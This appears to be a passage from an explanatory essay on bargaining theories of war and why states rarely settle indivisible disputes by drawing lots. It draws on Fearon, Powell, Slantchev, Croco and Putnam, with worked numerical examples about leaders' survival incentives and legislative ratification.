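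### Effort and the feeling of control

Suppose the battles over the forts are even, but A can call up reserves whenever it is down to its last fort, which raises its chance in that battle to two thirds. A's chance of winning the war then rises from 50 to 60 percent. If B knows about the reserves, the two sides can draw lots with odds of 60 to 40 in A's favor.

Effort becomes a problem when each side expects its own effort to be decisive. When war costs each side 20, both will accept some draw only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140 percent. For example, if A puts its own chance at 80 percent and B puts its own at 55, they could agree on a draw that gives A a 62 percent chance. The estimates can exceed 100 percent only by less than the total cost of the war, so that margin shrinks when war costs less. At a cost of 5 each, they must add up to less than 110 percent.

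Psychologists use the term illusion of control for people's tendency to overrate their influence over chance events. A leader with this illusion might prefer a war to a draw at the same odds, because generals can improve a war plan but not a coin toss. The student experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues gives only mixed support for this. Stronger players refused the coin too often when the sides were fairly balanced, as people who trusted their own efforts would, but accepted it too often when they were much stronger.

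The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known case that overconfidence leads to war. According to Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Blainey reasoned that at least one side that expected to win ends up losing, and concluded that a war needs optimism on both sides. But this argument is based only on wars, and rivals may have been just as optimistic in crises they settled peacefully. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, similarly point out that uncertainty is present in almost every crisis, yet few crises become wars. Slantchev also doubts that a state must expect victory before it will fight. A weak state may start a war it expects to lose if a short fight would win it better terms from an opponent that overrates it.

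Some of the effort comes before the war, when states arm. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) examines how costly efforts such as arming or spending on lawyers change what each side gets if talks fail, and therefore which settlements are possible. If the odds of a draw followed military strength, both sides would have a reason to arm before it. In Kimbrough and colleagues' contest model, two equal rivals would each spend 25 to improve their odds. If they spent that on arms before an even draw, each would expect 50 − 25 = 25, and the draw would save only the damage of battle. Fixing the odds in advance would remove the incentive to arm for the draw, but a side that expected to grow stronger would then have a reason to refuse.

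### Fighting as a way of bargaining

Most scholars now see war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than some agreement they could have reached without it, according to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025). In *Bargaining and War*, Wagner (2000) argues that war is part of bargaining rather than something that begins when bargaining ends, because nearly all wars end when states that could still fight on agree to stop. He concludes that explaining a war requires explaining why the states had to fight before they could agree.

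The record mostly supports him on how wars between states end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 such wars between 1816 and 1991, and 67 of them (64 percent) ended without total military victory.

#### Why a side may offer too little

Suppose B knows how strong it is but A does not. A strong B would win a war 80 percent of the time and a weak B 20 percent of the time, and A considers the two equally likely. With war costs of 20, fighting is worth 60 to a strong B and nothing to a weak one.

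A could play safe by offering B a draw with slightly more than a 60 percent chance of winning. B would accept whether it was weak or strong, and A would expect about 40. Or A could offer B a 5 percent chance. A weak B would accept, leaving A with 95. A strong B would fight, and A would expect 20 − 20 = 0. The low offer is worth 47.5 to A on average, compared with about 40 for the safe one, so A should make the low offer even though it leads to war half the time.

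Powell calls this a trade-off between risk and return, and it arises whether A offers a share of the prize or a chance of winning it. B cannot solve the problem by claiming to be strong, because a weak B would make the same claim to get a 60 percent chance instead of 5 percent.

#### What A learns from a battle

Slantchev's model shows how fighting can reveal what B's words cannot. Two players dispute a prize and also fight over several military objectives, like the four forts. In each period, one player makes an offer. If the other accepts, the war ends. If not, they fight a battle, one objective changes hands, and the player who refused makes the next offer. A player who loses every objective loses the prize, and each battle does both players some harm.

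Slantchev first supposes that both players know the chance of winning a battle. The player who moves first then offers the other just enough to make accepting now as good as waiting a round. The other accepts, and nobody fights. This supports Powell, because a long and unpredictable war is no harder to replace with a settlement than a war decided by a single random draw. The result depends on war being only a means to an end. Slantchev notes that in an earlier model by Alastair Smith, where players value their military position for its own sake, both sometimes prefer to fight.

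He then lets one player be unsure of the other's strength. In the war over the forts, a strong B would win each battle with a probability of two thirds and a weak B with a probability of one third. If A thinks the two equally likely and then loses the first battle, it should revise the probability that B is strong to

(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

A's estimate of its chance of winning the war falls from 50 to 22 percent, partly because it has lost a fort and partly because it now thinks B is probably strong. A weak B can bluff in negotiations, but it cannot keep winning battles. Battles are still a noisy signal, because a weak B wins a third of them. A can never be certain from battles alone whether B is weak or strong.

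B's offers and refusals are also evidence of its strength. A weak side has more to lose by refusing a reasonable offer, because it expects to do badly in the next battle. Slantchev argues that a side's willingness to use force and accept the losses often persuades an opponent more than the force itself. In his account, fighting loses its purpose once both sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree on who would win.

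In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev claimed that three rounds of offers would be enough to tell weak, moderately strong and very strong opponents apart. Slantchev (2006) withdrew that proof in a correction because it gave the uncertain player the wrong beliefs after an acceptable offer. Only a moderately strong opponent would make such an offer at that stage, so the offer would reveal its strength. If that opponent is patient enough, it does better to imitate a very strong one by making an offer it knows the other side will reject. Negotiation can therefore reveal less than the original article suggested.

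In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) argues that in nearly all wars the two sides fight for long periods without making serious offers. In his model, a rebel group that accepts an offer reveals that it is weak, and the government cannot credibly promise not to lower the offer afterwards. Weak rebels therefore have a reason to hold out, which makes it harder for the government to learn how strong the rebels are by making offers.

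#### How much learning explains

Learning seems a better explanation for short wars than for long ones. Powell cites a study of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 that lasted about fifteen months on average, which is a plausible time for two armies to learn each other's strength. But 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon, whom Powell quotes, thinks both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years.

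Learning can also make war more likely. In the 1930s Britain made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

Powell's reply fails, though, when each side's strength is private information, because the two sides do not agree on the odds that the draw should copy. A coin toss would not reveal those odds either, since a weak state is as likely to win it as a strong one. This objection should weaken as a war goes on and the two sides learn about each other's strength. If ignorance were the only obstacle, states at war over something indivisible might be expected to draw lots for it once they had learned enough. But the known draws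 between states, over commissioners and captured ships, were between governments at peace with each other.

### What a war does to the loser

In the running example, each side begins with a 50 percent chance of winning and a war value of 30. Suppose A wins a war, and B loses so much of its army that its chance in a second war falls to 10 percent. B's war value is then

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10,

so B would rather give up the prize than fight again. If B had lost a draw instead, its army would be intact and its war value would still be 30. The draw gives A the prize but takes away none of B's ability to seize it, and A should value winning the draw less for that reason.

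A lottery that reproduced all the war's effects would also have to leave B weak, so if A won the draw, B would have to scrap most of its army as well as let A have the prize. Powell's argument still holds in theory, because both sides would prefer such a draw to a war that did the same damage. But the draw now also depends on B's promise to disarm, which may be harder to keep than its promise to let A have the prize.

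War does not weaken the loser forever. Slantchev mentions the finding that states recover from wars fairly quickly, which other scholars call the Phoenix factor. B would have a reason to fight again as soon as its chance of winning rose above 20 percent. War therefore has the largest advantage over a draw when defeat is lasting, as when the loser ceases to exist as a state or a rebel army disbands.

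#### Fighting a rival before it grows

A state that expects its rival to become stronger has a further reason to prefer war. In Powell's version of this problem, A and B are dividing a prize that yields benefits every year, and B's chance of winning a war will soon rise by an amount D. War destroys a fraction d of the prize and eliminates the loser. If A cares enough about the future, it will attack now whenever

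D × (1 − d) > d,

which means that it would gain more by fighting now than the war would destroy. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in B's chance is enough. If war destroys 40 percent, as in the running example, the rise has to be more than 67 points.

B could promise to leave A a generous share later, but A has no reason to believe it, because B will be strong enough to take more. Likewise, if A won the prize by lot today, B could demand it back once B was stronger. But if A won a war, it would keep the prize for good in this model, because B would no longer exist.

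Powell adds that peace can be expensive if the holder must keep an army to guard the prize. Suppose the winner of an even draw had to spend 40 on guarding the prize, while the winner of a war would have nobody left to guard against. The draw would then be worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 to each side, no more than the war.

#### When neither side is eliminated

These arguments apply to wars that destroy one side, but in most wars between states, both sides survive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev therefore ask how fighting could solve a problem of trust when both states survive. In their model, a war is a series of battles that use up both sides' resources, and either side can launch a surprise attack after agreeing to peace.

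The obstacle in their model is that both sides want peace too much. If A attacked by surprise, B would soon prefer a settlement to a long war. A knows this, so it expects a surprise attack to bring a short war with few losses, and B cannot deter it. As the fighting destroys resources, less is left to win by continuing. Threats to resist become easier to believe, and at some point peace becomes safe for both sides, though by then the losses from the war may exceed the value of the prize.

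On this account, peace holds partly because fighting destroys resources that a draw would leave in place for the next attack. The model shows that this can happen but does not establish how many wars have ended this way. Still, it answers an obvious objection to the idea that states fight because they cannot trust each other, namely that they usually make peace with the same enemy in the end.

### Holding the prize while the war lasts

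Fearon's model and most later ones treat war as if it ended at once. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) models a war that lasts, in which each side keeps part of the prize during the fighting. Its leading example is the Tamil Tigers, who began a war in 1983 for a separate state in Sri Lanka. The government defeated them after about 25 years, but for more than two decades of the war they had some of what they were fighting for, ruling their own territory with a capital at Kilinochchi, working courts and a bank.

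In the model, a war lasts T periods. During it A holds a share q of the prize and B holds the rest, and at the end A wins everything with probability p. Fighting costs the two sides cA and cB per period. Each side also has a discount factor, δA or δB, a number below 1 that measures its patience: a benefit one period away is worth that fraction of the same benefit today. War breaks out when

(1 − δA^T) × cA + (1 − δB^T) × cB < (δA^T − δB^T) × (p − q).

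The left side is the cost of the war to both parties, as they value it at the start. The right side is large when the more patient party is strong but holds little of the prize during the war.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let A be a government that would win with a probability of 90 percent but holds only 20 percent of the disputed land during the war, and let B be the rebels who hold the other 80. Fighting costs each side 10 per period on a prize of 100. The government is patient and gives the period after the war 80 percent of the weight in its decision. The rebels give it 20 percent. The war is then worth

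0.2 × (20 − 10) + 0.8 × 90 = 74

to the government and

0.8 × (80 − 10) + 0.2 × 10 = 58

to the rebels. Together they would need 132 to keep the peace, and there is only 100 to share.

An immediate draw cannot help, because the two sides' expected shares would also add up to 100. A draw at the war's odds of 90 to 10 would be worth 90 to the government, which would gladly accept it. The rebels would get an expected 10 and would rather fight, since fighting is worth 58 to them.

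Spaniel and colleagues find that war is most likely when the fighting would last a moderate length of time. The sides would settle if the war ended at once, because the rebels would have no time to enjoy their territory, or if it never ended, because the government would have no victory to wait for. They would also settle if they were equally patient, or if each side's share during the war matched its chance of winning. In extensions of the model, war remains possible when the length of the fighting is uncertain and when the sides can keep negotiating.

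A more elaborate lottery would still be better than the war for both sides. The rebels could keep their 80 percent for as long as the war would have lasted, and then the two sides would draw for everything, with a 90 percent chance for the government and 10 percent for the rebels. Without any fighting, the agreement would be worth 76 to the government and 66 to the rebels. But when the draw came, the rebels would face the same choice as at the start, between an expected 10 from the draw and 58 from a new war. Spaniel and colleagues compare this agreement to a weighted coin flip for an indivisible prize, since both would avoid a war but neither is credible.

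The Tigers' history is good evidence that a losing side can gain a great deal while a war lasts. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the mechanism, which also requires the Tigers to have cared less about the future than the government did. They may simply have hoped to win. Spaniel and colleagues describe the insurgents in Vietnam and Afghanistan as the patient side, and the United States as the side that fought to put off a loss.

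## Getting leaders to sign when they may be punished for losing by chance

So far A and B have each behaved like one person who wants the prize but would rather avoid a war. In practice a president, a king or a party leader has to sign the agreement. That person's career depends on how people at home react to the result, so a lottery that benefits the country can still hurt the leader who agreed to it.

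### The leader's own odds

Suppose A's leader cares only about staying in office, and that a war and a draw would each give A an even chance of the prize. If A wins, she keeps office with a probability of 0.9, whichever way it won. If A loses a war, she keeps office with a probability of 0.5. If A loses a draw, the probability is only 0.1, because people blame her for gambling the prize away. A war gives her an overall chance of survival of

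0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70,

and a draw gives her

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

She chooses war, although it is worth 30 to her country and the draw is worth 50.

Her odds of winning and her reward for winning are the same either way, so only the penalty for losing differs, and she just has to compare 0.5 with 0.1. The 40 that the war would destroy does not affect her choice unless people at home hold it against her.

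Giving A better odds in the draw would not solve the problem. She would need a 75 percent chance of winning the draw to match the 0.70 from war, but B would rather fight than give A more than a 70 percent chance. So she would refuse every draw that both countries prefer to war. B's leader has to sign too, and if he faces the same penalties, he also needs a 75 percent chance.

These figures are invented, and few leaders care only about office. If the leader also values the prize and the losses as her country does, the draw gives her 20 more than the war but lowers her chance of keeping office by 0.2. She would then refuse the draw only if she valued office at more than 100, the value of the whole prize. She might well value it that highly if she thinks of office as her life's work, but perhaps not if she is near the end of her last term.

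The answer can also reverse if losing a war puts her life or freedom at risk. Let keeping office be worth 1 to her, losing it peacefully 0, and exile or death −1. Suppose that if she falls after a lost war, she faces exile or death, but that if she falls after a draw, she simply retires. There is a 25 percent chance that A loses a war and she falls, so war is now worth

0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45,

which is less than the 0.50 from the draw. But if angry officers would also shoot a leader who lost a province by lot, the draw would be worth only 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, and she would go back to preferring war.

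One unwilling leader is enough to stop a draw. A dictator who expects to die if he loses a war may be eager to sign, but his elected rival may refuse because he risks only early retirement.

### How leaders fare after a war

The example depends on how defeat affects leaders, which political scientists have studied mostly for wars. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) examined how conflicts and their outcomes, along with many other domestic and international factors, affect how long leaders stay in office. They found that what a leader gains or loses from a conflict depends heavily on the country's political institutions, and that war does not necessarily leave leaders worse off.

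This is directly relevant to Fearon's puzzle because, if war is wasteful for two countries but not for their leaders, a bargaining range can exist for the countries without existing for the leaders who negotiate. However, the finding covers only what leaders gain and lose from war, and includes no comparison with leaders who lost something by a peaceful method, let alone by lottery.

Defeat is more dangerous for some leaders than for others. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) counts leaders as culpable for a war if they were in charge when it began, or if they came to power during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Using a dataset she built, she found that people at home were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost but spared other leaders who lost. In her later book, *Peace at What Price?*, she reports that culpable leaders are significantly more likely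 to be punished at home if they fail to win.

By analogy, a leader who signs an agreement to draw lots is plainly responsible for the draw and cannot say she inherited it if she loses. She would plausibly be unlikely to survive losing, but not necessarily less likely than after a war she had started, because she would be responsible for that war too.

Croco also found that culpable leaders were more likely than others to achieve favourable outcomes in war, possibly because they have more to lose and so try harder. If A's leader could raise her country's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 percent by spending more money and lives, her own chance of survival would rise from 70 to 74 percent. After signing an agreement to hold a lottery, she could do nothing more to improve her chances.

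#### Exile and prison

A leader's fate after losing office also matters. Goemans (2008) points out in *Which Way Out?* that leaders can leave through ill health, by regular means, or irregularly, as in a coup, and that how they leave significantly affects what happens to them afterward. Counting how many leaders lost office after defeat would therefore miss much of what they had to fear.

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric studied what happens when exile becomes less safe. In 1998 Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former leader of Chile, the first time a foreign state had arrested a leader for international crimes. Before then, according to Krcmaric, whether leaders were culpable for such crimes had no effect on whether they went into exile or on how long civil conflicts lasted. Afterwards, culpable leaders became less likely to go into exile, and civil conflicts lasted longer.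 He argues that leaders who could no longer retire safely abroad clung to power and gambled on recovering their position.

The prospect of prison or death can therefore give a leader a reason to prefer a draw before a war, as in the example above, but a reason to keep fighting once a war is going badly. She might still welcome a draw then, but her enemy is winning and has little reason to offer her good odds.

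### Leaders who want to gamble

A leader in trouble may want a risky choice. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models a leader who cares only about staying in office. She depends on the selectorate, the people whose support keeps her in power. Each member is more likely to support her if the country gets more of the prize, and she stays in office if more than half of them do.

In the simplest version, each member supports her with a probability equal to x, the share of the prize that the country gets. With n members, her chance of staying in office is approximately

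Φ(√n × (x − 0.5)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50 percent. With 200 members, the number Goemans and Fey use in their illustration, the formula gives these chances:

| Country's share of the prize | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 99.8% |

A few percentage points of the prize affect her chance of survival far more near the middle than at either end. Suppose she is about to get 40 percent of the prize for certain, which gives her an 8 percent chance of survival. A draw that gave her country a 40 percent chance of the whole prize would be worth the same to the country on average, but would raise her chance of survival to 40 percent. She could do better still with a two-in-three chance of getting 60 percent and a one-in-three chance of getting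 nothing. This also averages 40 percent, but gives her a 61 percent chance of survival. If she is about to get 60 percent for certain, she should refuse to gamble, because a 60 percent chance of the whole prize would cut her chance of survival from 92 to 60 percent.

So a leader with no personal taste for gambling can seek risk when her country is losing and avoid it when her country is winning. Goemans and Fey offer this in answer to Fearon's doubt that many leaders like risk. They think he meant leaders who always like risk, and that leaders who like it in some circumstances are not rare.

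Whether two leaders can agree then depends on how demanding their selectorates are. If both selectorates are equally hard to please, the two leaders' chances of survival always add up to 100 percent in this version of the model, so anything that makes one safer endangers the other. If B's selectorate is harder to please, so that each share of the prize brings B's leader only three quarters as much support, an equal division would leave A's leader with a 50 percent chance of survival and B's with about 4 percent. A draw for the whole prize with equal odds would give each about 50 percent. A draw can therefore suit leaders better than dividing the prize when their publics would punish a compromise.

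This seems to make the scarcity of draws harder to explain. But the selectorate in this model cares only about what the country ends up with, not how it got there. In the earlier example, A's leader would then be as likely to survive losing a draw as losing a war. Her overall chances would be the same either way, so any dislike of war would make her choose the draw. Dependence on supporters is therefore not enough to explain why leaders refuse lotteries. Supporters must also punish a loss by lot more severely than a loss in war, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

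#### Germany's gamble in 1917

Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare during the First World War. They write that by the end of 1916, Germany's political leaders were so desperate for a peace good enough to satisfy people at home that they chose it knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have ended the war and removed Germany's need to gamble.

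The case suggests that leaders will accept enormous risks and that chance alone does not deter them. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because German leaders could have feared for their positions, believed that the submarines would win the war, or both. Goemans and Fey argue that hidden information and doubts about a leader's character explain the decision poorly, but a single case chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how often the theory holds.

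The submarine campaign also differed from a lottery in ways that would matter to people at home. Naval officers could try to improve its odds, and success would have looked like a German achievement. A leader who wants risk can find other such gambles in war, such as stripping soldiers from one part of the front to attack in another or trying a new weapon, without proposing a lottery.

#### A promise that supporters cannot make

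In the running example, A's people would gain by promising to punish their leader no more harshly for losing a draw than for losing a war. The leader would then have no reason to prefer war, and the country could expect 50 instead of 30. But if they lost the draw, nothing would force them to keep the promise.

Goemans and Fey identify this problem in war. A selectorate cannot commit to keeping leaders who do badly or to withholding its reward from those who win. The promise that fails here is between a leader and her own people, whereas Powell's explanation for war concerns promises between two states. The leader would therefore still face this problem even if she could trust the foreign enemy completely.

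### Blame for agreeing and blame for losing

If people forgive a lost war more readily than a lost draw, one possible reason is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or promise. If A's leader has sworn never to give up an island, she breaks her word by signing an agreement that may give it away. She suffers this damage even if she wins the draw, though winning would probably reduce it. Researchers often study audience costs by asking people to judge an invented leader who threatens to use force and then backs down. Agreeing to an even chance is a smaller retreat, so these experiments give only weak evidence of how people would judge a draw.

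Another possible reason is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The result of an even draw doesn't change whether agreeing to it was a good idea, but the decision looks foolish after a loss and clever after a win. Penny Chenery's stable lost a coin toss in 1969, which left her with an unborn foal that grew up to be Secretariat, arguably the greatest racehorse of all time. Nobody is likely to call her foolish for agreeing to the toss, but the same decision would look worse if the foal had been slow.

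Outcome bias alone cannot explain the gap between 0.5 and 0.1, because it should also count against a leader who loses a war. Something else would have to make losing a draw look worse. Perhaps a different result is easier to imagine for a draw than for a war. A leader who loses a draw also cannot blame the weather, the generals or the enemy's strength, or point to the enemy's heavy losses, as a leader defeated in war can. These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

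#### Does chance protect the leader?

The opposite view is that a draw should protect leaders, because nobody chose the result. Wapner, who proposes settling American budget disputes with a biased coin, writes that children who flip a coin cannot blame themselves or each other for the result. He adds that his scheme would spare a party the worry of having to back down. He does not test either claim.

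The argument has some merit, since the winner of a draw has not beaten the loser and no negotiator has conceded anything. But unlike children who toss a coin for the front seat, a leader is gambling with something that belongs to other people, and she chose to let chance decide it.

Croco's findings suggest that luck alone does not protect leaders from blame. Luck also affects wars, yet people punish leaders who took their country into a war and lost it. They seem to spare leaders who did not choose the war. If people treated a lottery the same way, they would blame the leader who signed the agreement, however fair the lottery was.

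The same findings suggest that a leader might escape blame for losing a draw if her political opponents were the ones who agreed to it. Suppose a government signs a treaty that provides for a draw if talks fail, and the talks fail ten years later, when its opponents are in power. The new leader could lose the draw and blame her predecessor. But a successor from the same party might still take the blame, because Croco counts such leaders as culpable too.

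### Why a court protects leaders better than a coin

Leaders sometimes hand a decision to an outsider to avoid blame. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders who expect voluntary concessions to do them serious political damage at home look for "political cover" in an international legal ruling. A leader can more easily justify giving up land if a court has ordered it. They tested this on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about territorial claims. Leaders were more likely to choose a court or arbitration over direct negotiation when they were highly accountable to political opponents at home, and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public at home.

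This fits the idea that rulings give leaders cover, but the study measures when leaders go to court, not what happens to them when they lose there. Leaders who are accountable to an opposition may also choose courts for other reasons, such as being used to obeying judges at home. If the cover explanation is right and a draw gave the same cover as a ruling, the leaders with the most to fear from a concession should also be the most interested in a draw. Draws are rare, which is weak evidence that leaders do not expect them to give that cover, though there are many other possible causes.

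A survey experiment with 494 people in India gives more direct evidence about the public. Respondents read about a dispute over three small fictional islands, in which the Indian government gave two of them to China or Pakistan. They were more willing to support this when an international court had ordered it, but no less worried that the other country would demand more territory later. They were judging a policy in an imaginary case, and the experiment had no version in which India lost the islands by lot.

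A leader risks losing whether she goes to court or agrees to a lottery, but if she has many promises to keep, she will find a court case much easier to explain. She can go to court while still insisting that the whole island belongs to her country, and she can tell voters that she expects the judges to agree. If she agrees to an even draw, she accepts that the other side should have as good a chance as her own, and so gives up half of her claim, on average, before the draw is held.

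The judges also give a reason for the result. *Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel 2013) argues that international law helps leaders settle a dispute when the legal principles are clear and one state has the stronger claim. Each side can then see roughly where a settlement should lie. A leader on the losing side can tell her people that their claim was weak. After losing a lottery, she can only tell them that they were unlucky, and some will ask why she left the matter to luck.

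Courts lose some of this advantage when the law gives no clear answer or the judges look biased. Li argues that a court can seem less legitimate to people in a superpower if a key decision maker comes from a rival power. An experiment in the United States tested this by varying the nationality of the International Court of Justice judge who cast the tie-breaking vote against the country. A leader whose people distrust the judges might find a lottery easier to defend than a ruling, because no judge decides the outcome.

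### What nobody has measured here

None of these studies measured how people punish a leader who loses a national stake by lot. States have held almost no such draws, so there are few cases to study. The closest evidence is Croco's work, which shows that punishment depends on a leader's responsibility for the original choice, and the Indian survey, which shows that the method of settlement can change how people react to the same loss.

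An experiment could combine the two. Researchers could tell different groups that their country had lost the same islands in a war, in negotiations, in court or in a lottery with even odds, and ask each group whether the leader should stay in office. They could ask other groups about a leader who had agreed to the lottery but did not yet know the result. If those groups already wanted her gone, the likely reason would be audience costs or a dislike of lotteries. If people turned against her only after a loss, outcome bias would be more likely. If losing the lottery hurt her no more than losing a war, the leader in the example would no longer have a reason to choose war.

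## Getting the agreement ratified at home

Even if both leaders accept the personal risk and sign an agreement to draw lots, a legislature may still have to approve it, a coalition partner may threaten to bring down the government over it, or the army may refuse to leave the disputed land.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiations as a two-level game. The negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the people at home who have to accept the result. A side's win-set is the set of all agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal has to be in both sides' win-sets. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but these were rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons.

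An agreement can be ratified without a vote or any democratic process. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. Whoever gives approval can only accept or reject the deal, because any change to the text reopens the talks. A parliament therefore can't raise its country's chance in the draw from 50 to 60 percent without renegotiating.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body that must consent to a change. Some, such as the U.S. Senate, get this power from a constitution, and others, such as the parties in a coalition government, from the political situation. Change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, counts many in the United States and Italy but only one in each of Britain and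 Greece. A large number of veto players need not stop a lottery, though, because ten who all expect a war and prefer a lottery to it would approve the lottery as readily as a single veto player would.

### Voting before or after the draw

The timing of the vote matters more for a lottery than for most treaties, because the draw replaces an even chance with a complete win or a complete loss. If both legislatures vote after the draw and B has lost, fighting is still worth 30 to B, so its legislators would reject the result and void the draw.

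If only A's legislature votes after the draw, A takes the prize when it wins, but when it loses, its legislature rejects the result and the two sides fight. The agreement is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 to A and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 to B. B should not sign, because it would get 30 by fighting without a draw.

B does not need complete certainty about A's legislature, however. If r is the probability that it would reject a loss, and B would always accept one, B expects

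0.5 × [(1 − r) × 100 + r × 30] = 50 − 35r.

This is more than 30 as long as r is below about 57 percent. B can therefore sign if it thinks A's legislature has more than about a 43 percent chance of accepting defeat.

Putnam uses the term involuntary defection for a negotiator's failure to deliver because people at home refuse. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never ratified the change. By contrast, President Carter kept his promise at the 1978 Bonn summit to free American oil prices, though he could have been tempted to break it because Germany and Japan had already carried out their side of the bargain. Congress had been blocking the change, and Carter might not have been able to keep his promise if it had needed another vote, but he could free prices by administrative decision.

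Both legislatures should therefore vote before the draw, on the odds, the procedure and the transfer of the prize together. They have to bind both their successors and themselves once they know the result. A court case can take years, but the two governments could hold a draw an hour after the second legislature votes, leaving no time for an election in between. But transferring a province may also require laws on money, courts and citizenship, and each law left until later gives the losing legislature another chance to stop the transfer. Even if the legislatures approve everything before the draw, the loser might still break the agreement once it is in force.

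### What each faction pays for a war

So far each side has had a single value for war, but the costs and benefits of a war fall unevenly within a country. Suppose A has three factions. Landowners would get most of the prize, townspeople would bear most of the costs of a war, and arms makers would profit from the fighting. The figures are invented, but they add up to the same totals for A as before.

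| Faction in A | Share of the prize if A wins | Cost of a war | Expected value of war | Expected value of an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 60 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Townspeople | 40 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Arms makers | 0 | −3 (a gain) | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The draw and the war give A the same chance of winning, so each faction's gain from choosing the draw equals the burden the war would place on it. That gain is 4 for landowners and 19 for townspeople, however much either group wants the prize. Any faction that the war would burden should prefer a draw at the same odds.

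If such a faction vetoes the draw, it must have some other reason. It may be voting after a loss, or it may not expect a war if the draw falls through. A faction like the arms makers has a simpler reason, because it gains from the fighting.

### When legislators do not expect a war

Legislators compare an agreement with what they think will happen without it. Tsebelis usually calls this alternative the status quo, but notes that "default solution" is more accurate because rejecting a proposal doesn't always leave things as they were. Putnam argues that the less people fear having no agreement, the smaller the win-set becomes.

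Suppose A already holds the prize, and w is the probability that B will attack if there is no agreement. Rejecting the draw is then worth

(1 − w) × 100 + w × 30 = 100 − 70w

to A. An even draw is worth 50, so A's legislators should approve it only if they put the chance of war above about 71 percent. A leader who has seen secret reports and puts the chance at 90 percent would want the draw, while a legislator who puts it at 50 percent would vote against it. Neither of them has to be irrational or to gain from war.

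The voting rule then affects which odds can be approved. Suppose A's senators disagree only about the chance of war, and their estimates are spread evenly between 40 and 100 percent. About 48 percent of them would vote for an even draw. A simple majority would require a draw that gave A at least a 51 percent chance, and a two-thirds majority would require 58 percent. B would still accept either draw, because it would have more than a 30 percent chance. But if every senator had to agree, A would need 72 percent. That would leave B with 28 percent, which is too low for B to accept, so no draw would be acceptable to both countries.

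A strict rule can therefore improve A's odds, unless it is so strict that it prevents a deal. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam notes that such warnings are a normal bargaining tactic, and that negotiators often misjudge politics in the other country. Since A could be bluffing about what it can get ratified, B might not believe a warning that is true.

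Publicity probably makes approval harder. Putnam argues that when an issue becomes politically prominent, it draws in groups that worry less about having no agreement, which is one reason diplomats value secrecy. A government that asks its legislature to approve risking a province in a lottery could hardly keep the proposal out of the news.

### Buying off the factions that gain from war

In the example, the arms makers lose 3 if A chooses the draw, while the landowners and townspeople together gain 23. The winners could pay the arms makers 4 and still be 19 better off. Governments make such payments. The Carter White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to senators wavering over the Panama Canal Treaty.

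In *War as a Redistributive Problem*, Davis (2021) argues that the political influence of those who gain from war matters less when a government can easily move value from one group to another. If such transfers involved no loss or opposition, a government would do best to choose whatever benefits the country most and then share out the proceeds, however much it favours the arms makers. Transfers are usually harder than that, because taxes waste part of what they raise and voters may object to the government taking money from soldiers to compensate arms firms for a war that never happened.

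In Davis's model, one group receives the proceeds of a war and another receives the proceeds of peace. The government then taxes one to pay the other, and part of the money is lost in the transfer. Both groups are risk-averse. In his example, a war would leave the country with 4 on average, and a peaceful settlement with 6. The government cares three times as much about the group that gains from war, so it wants that group to have three quarters of whatever the country gets.

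After a settlement, the government takes 4.5 from the group that gains from peace, but only 30 percent of this reaches the other group, which ends up with 1.35. That group would have kept 3 on average after a war, so the government chooses war. The paper's printed scores are 3.02 for war and 2.02 for peace, but its formula gives about 1.54 and 1.31, so war still scores higher.

Davis does not consider lotteries, but his formula can be applied to them. Suppose that, instead of a settlement, the country has an even chance of getting 8 or 2, the same prizes and odds as in the war but without the losses from fighting. The government would prefer this draw to war only if more than about 56 percent of each transfer reached the group that gains from war. For a guaranteed settlement of 5, the draw's average value, 41 percent would be enough. The government in this model dislikes risk, so a larger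 share of each transfer must reach that group under a lottery than under a division with the same average value.

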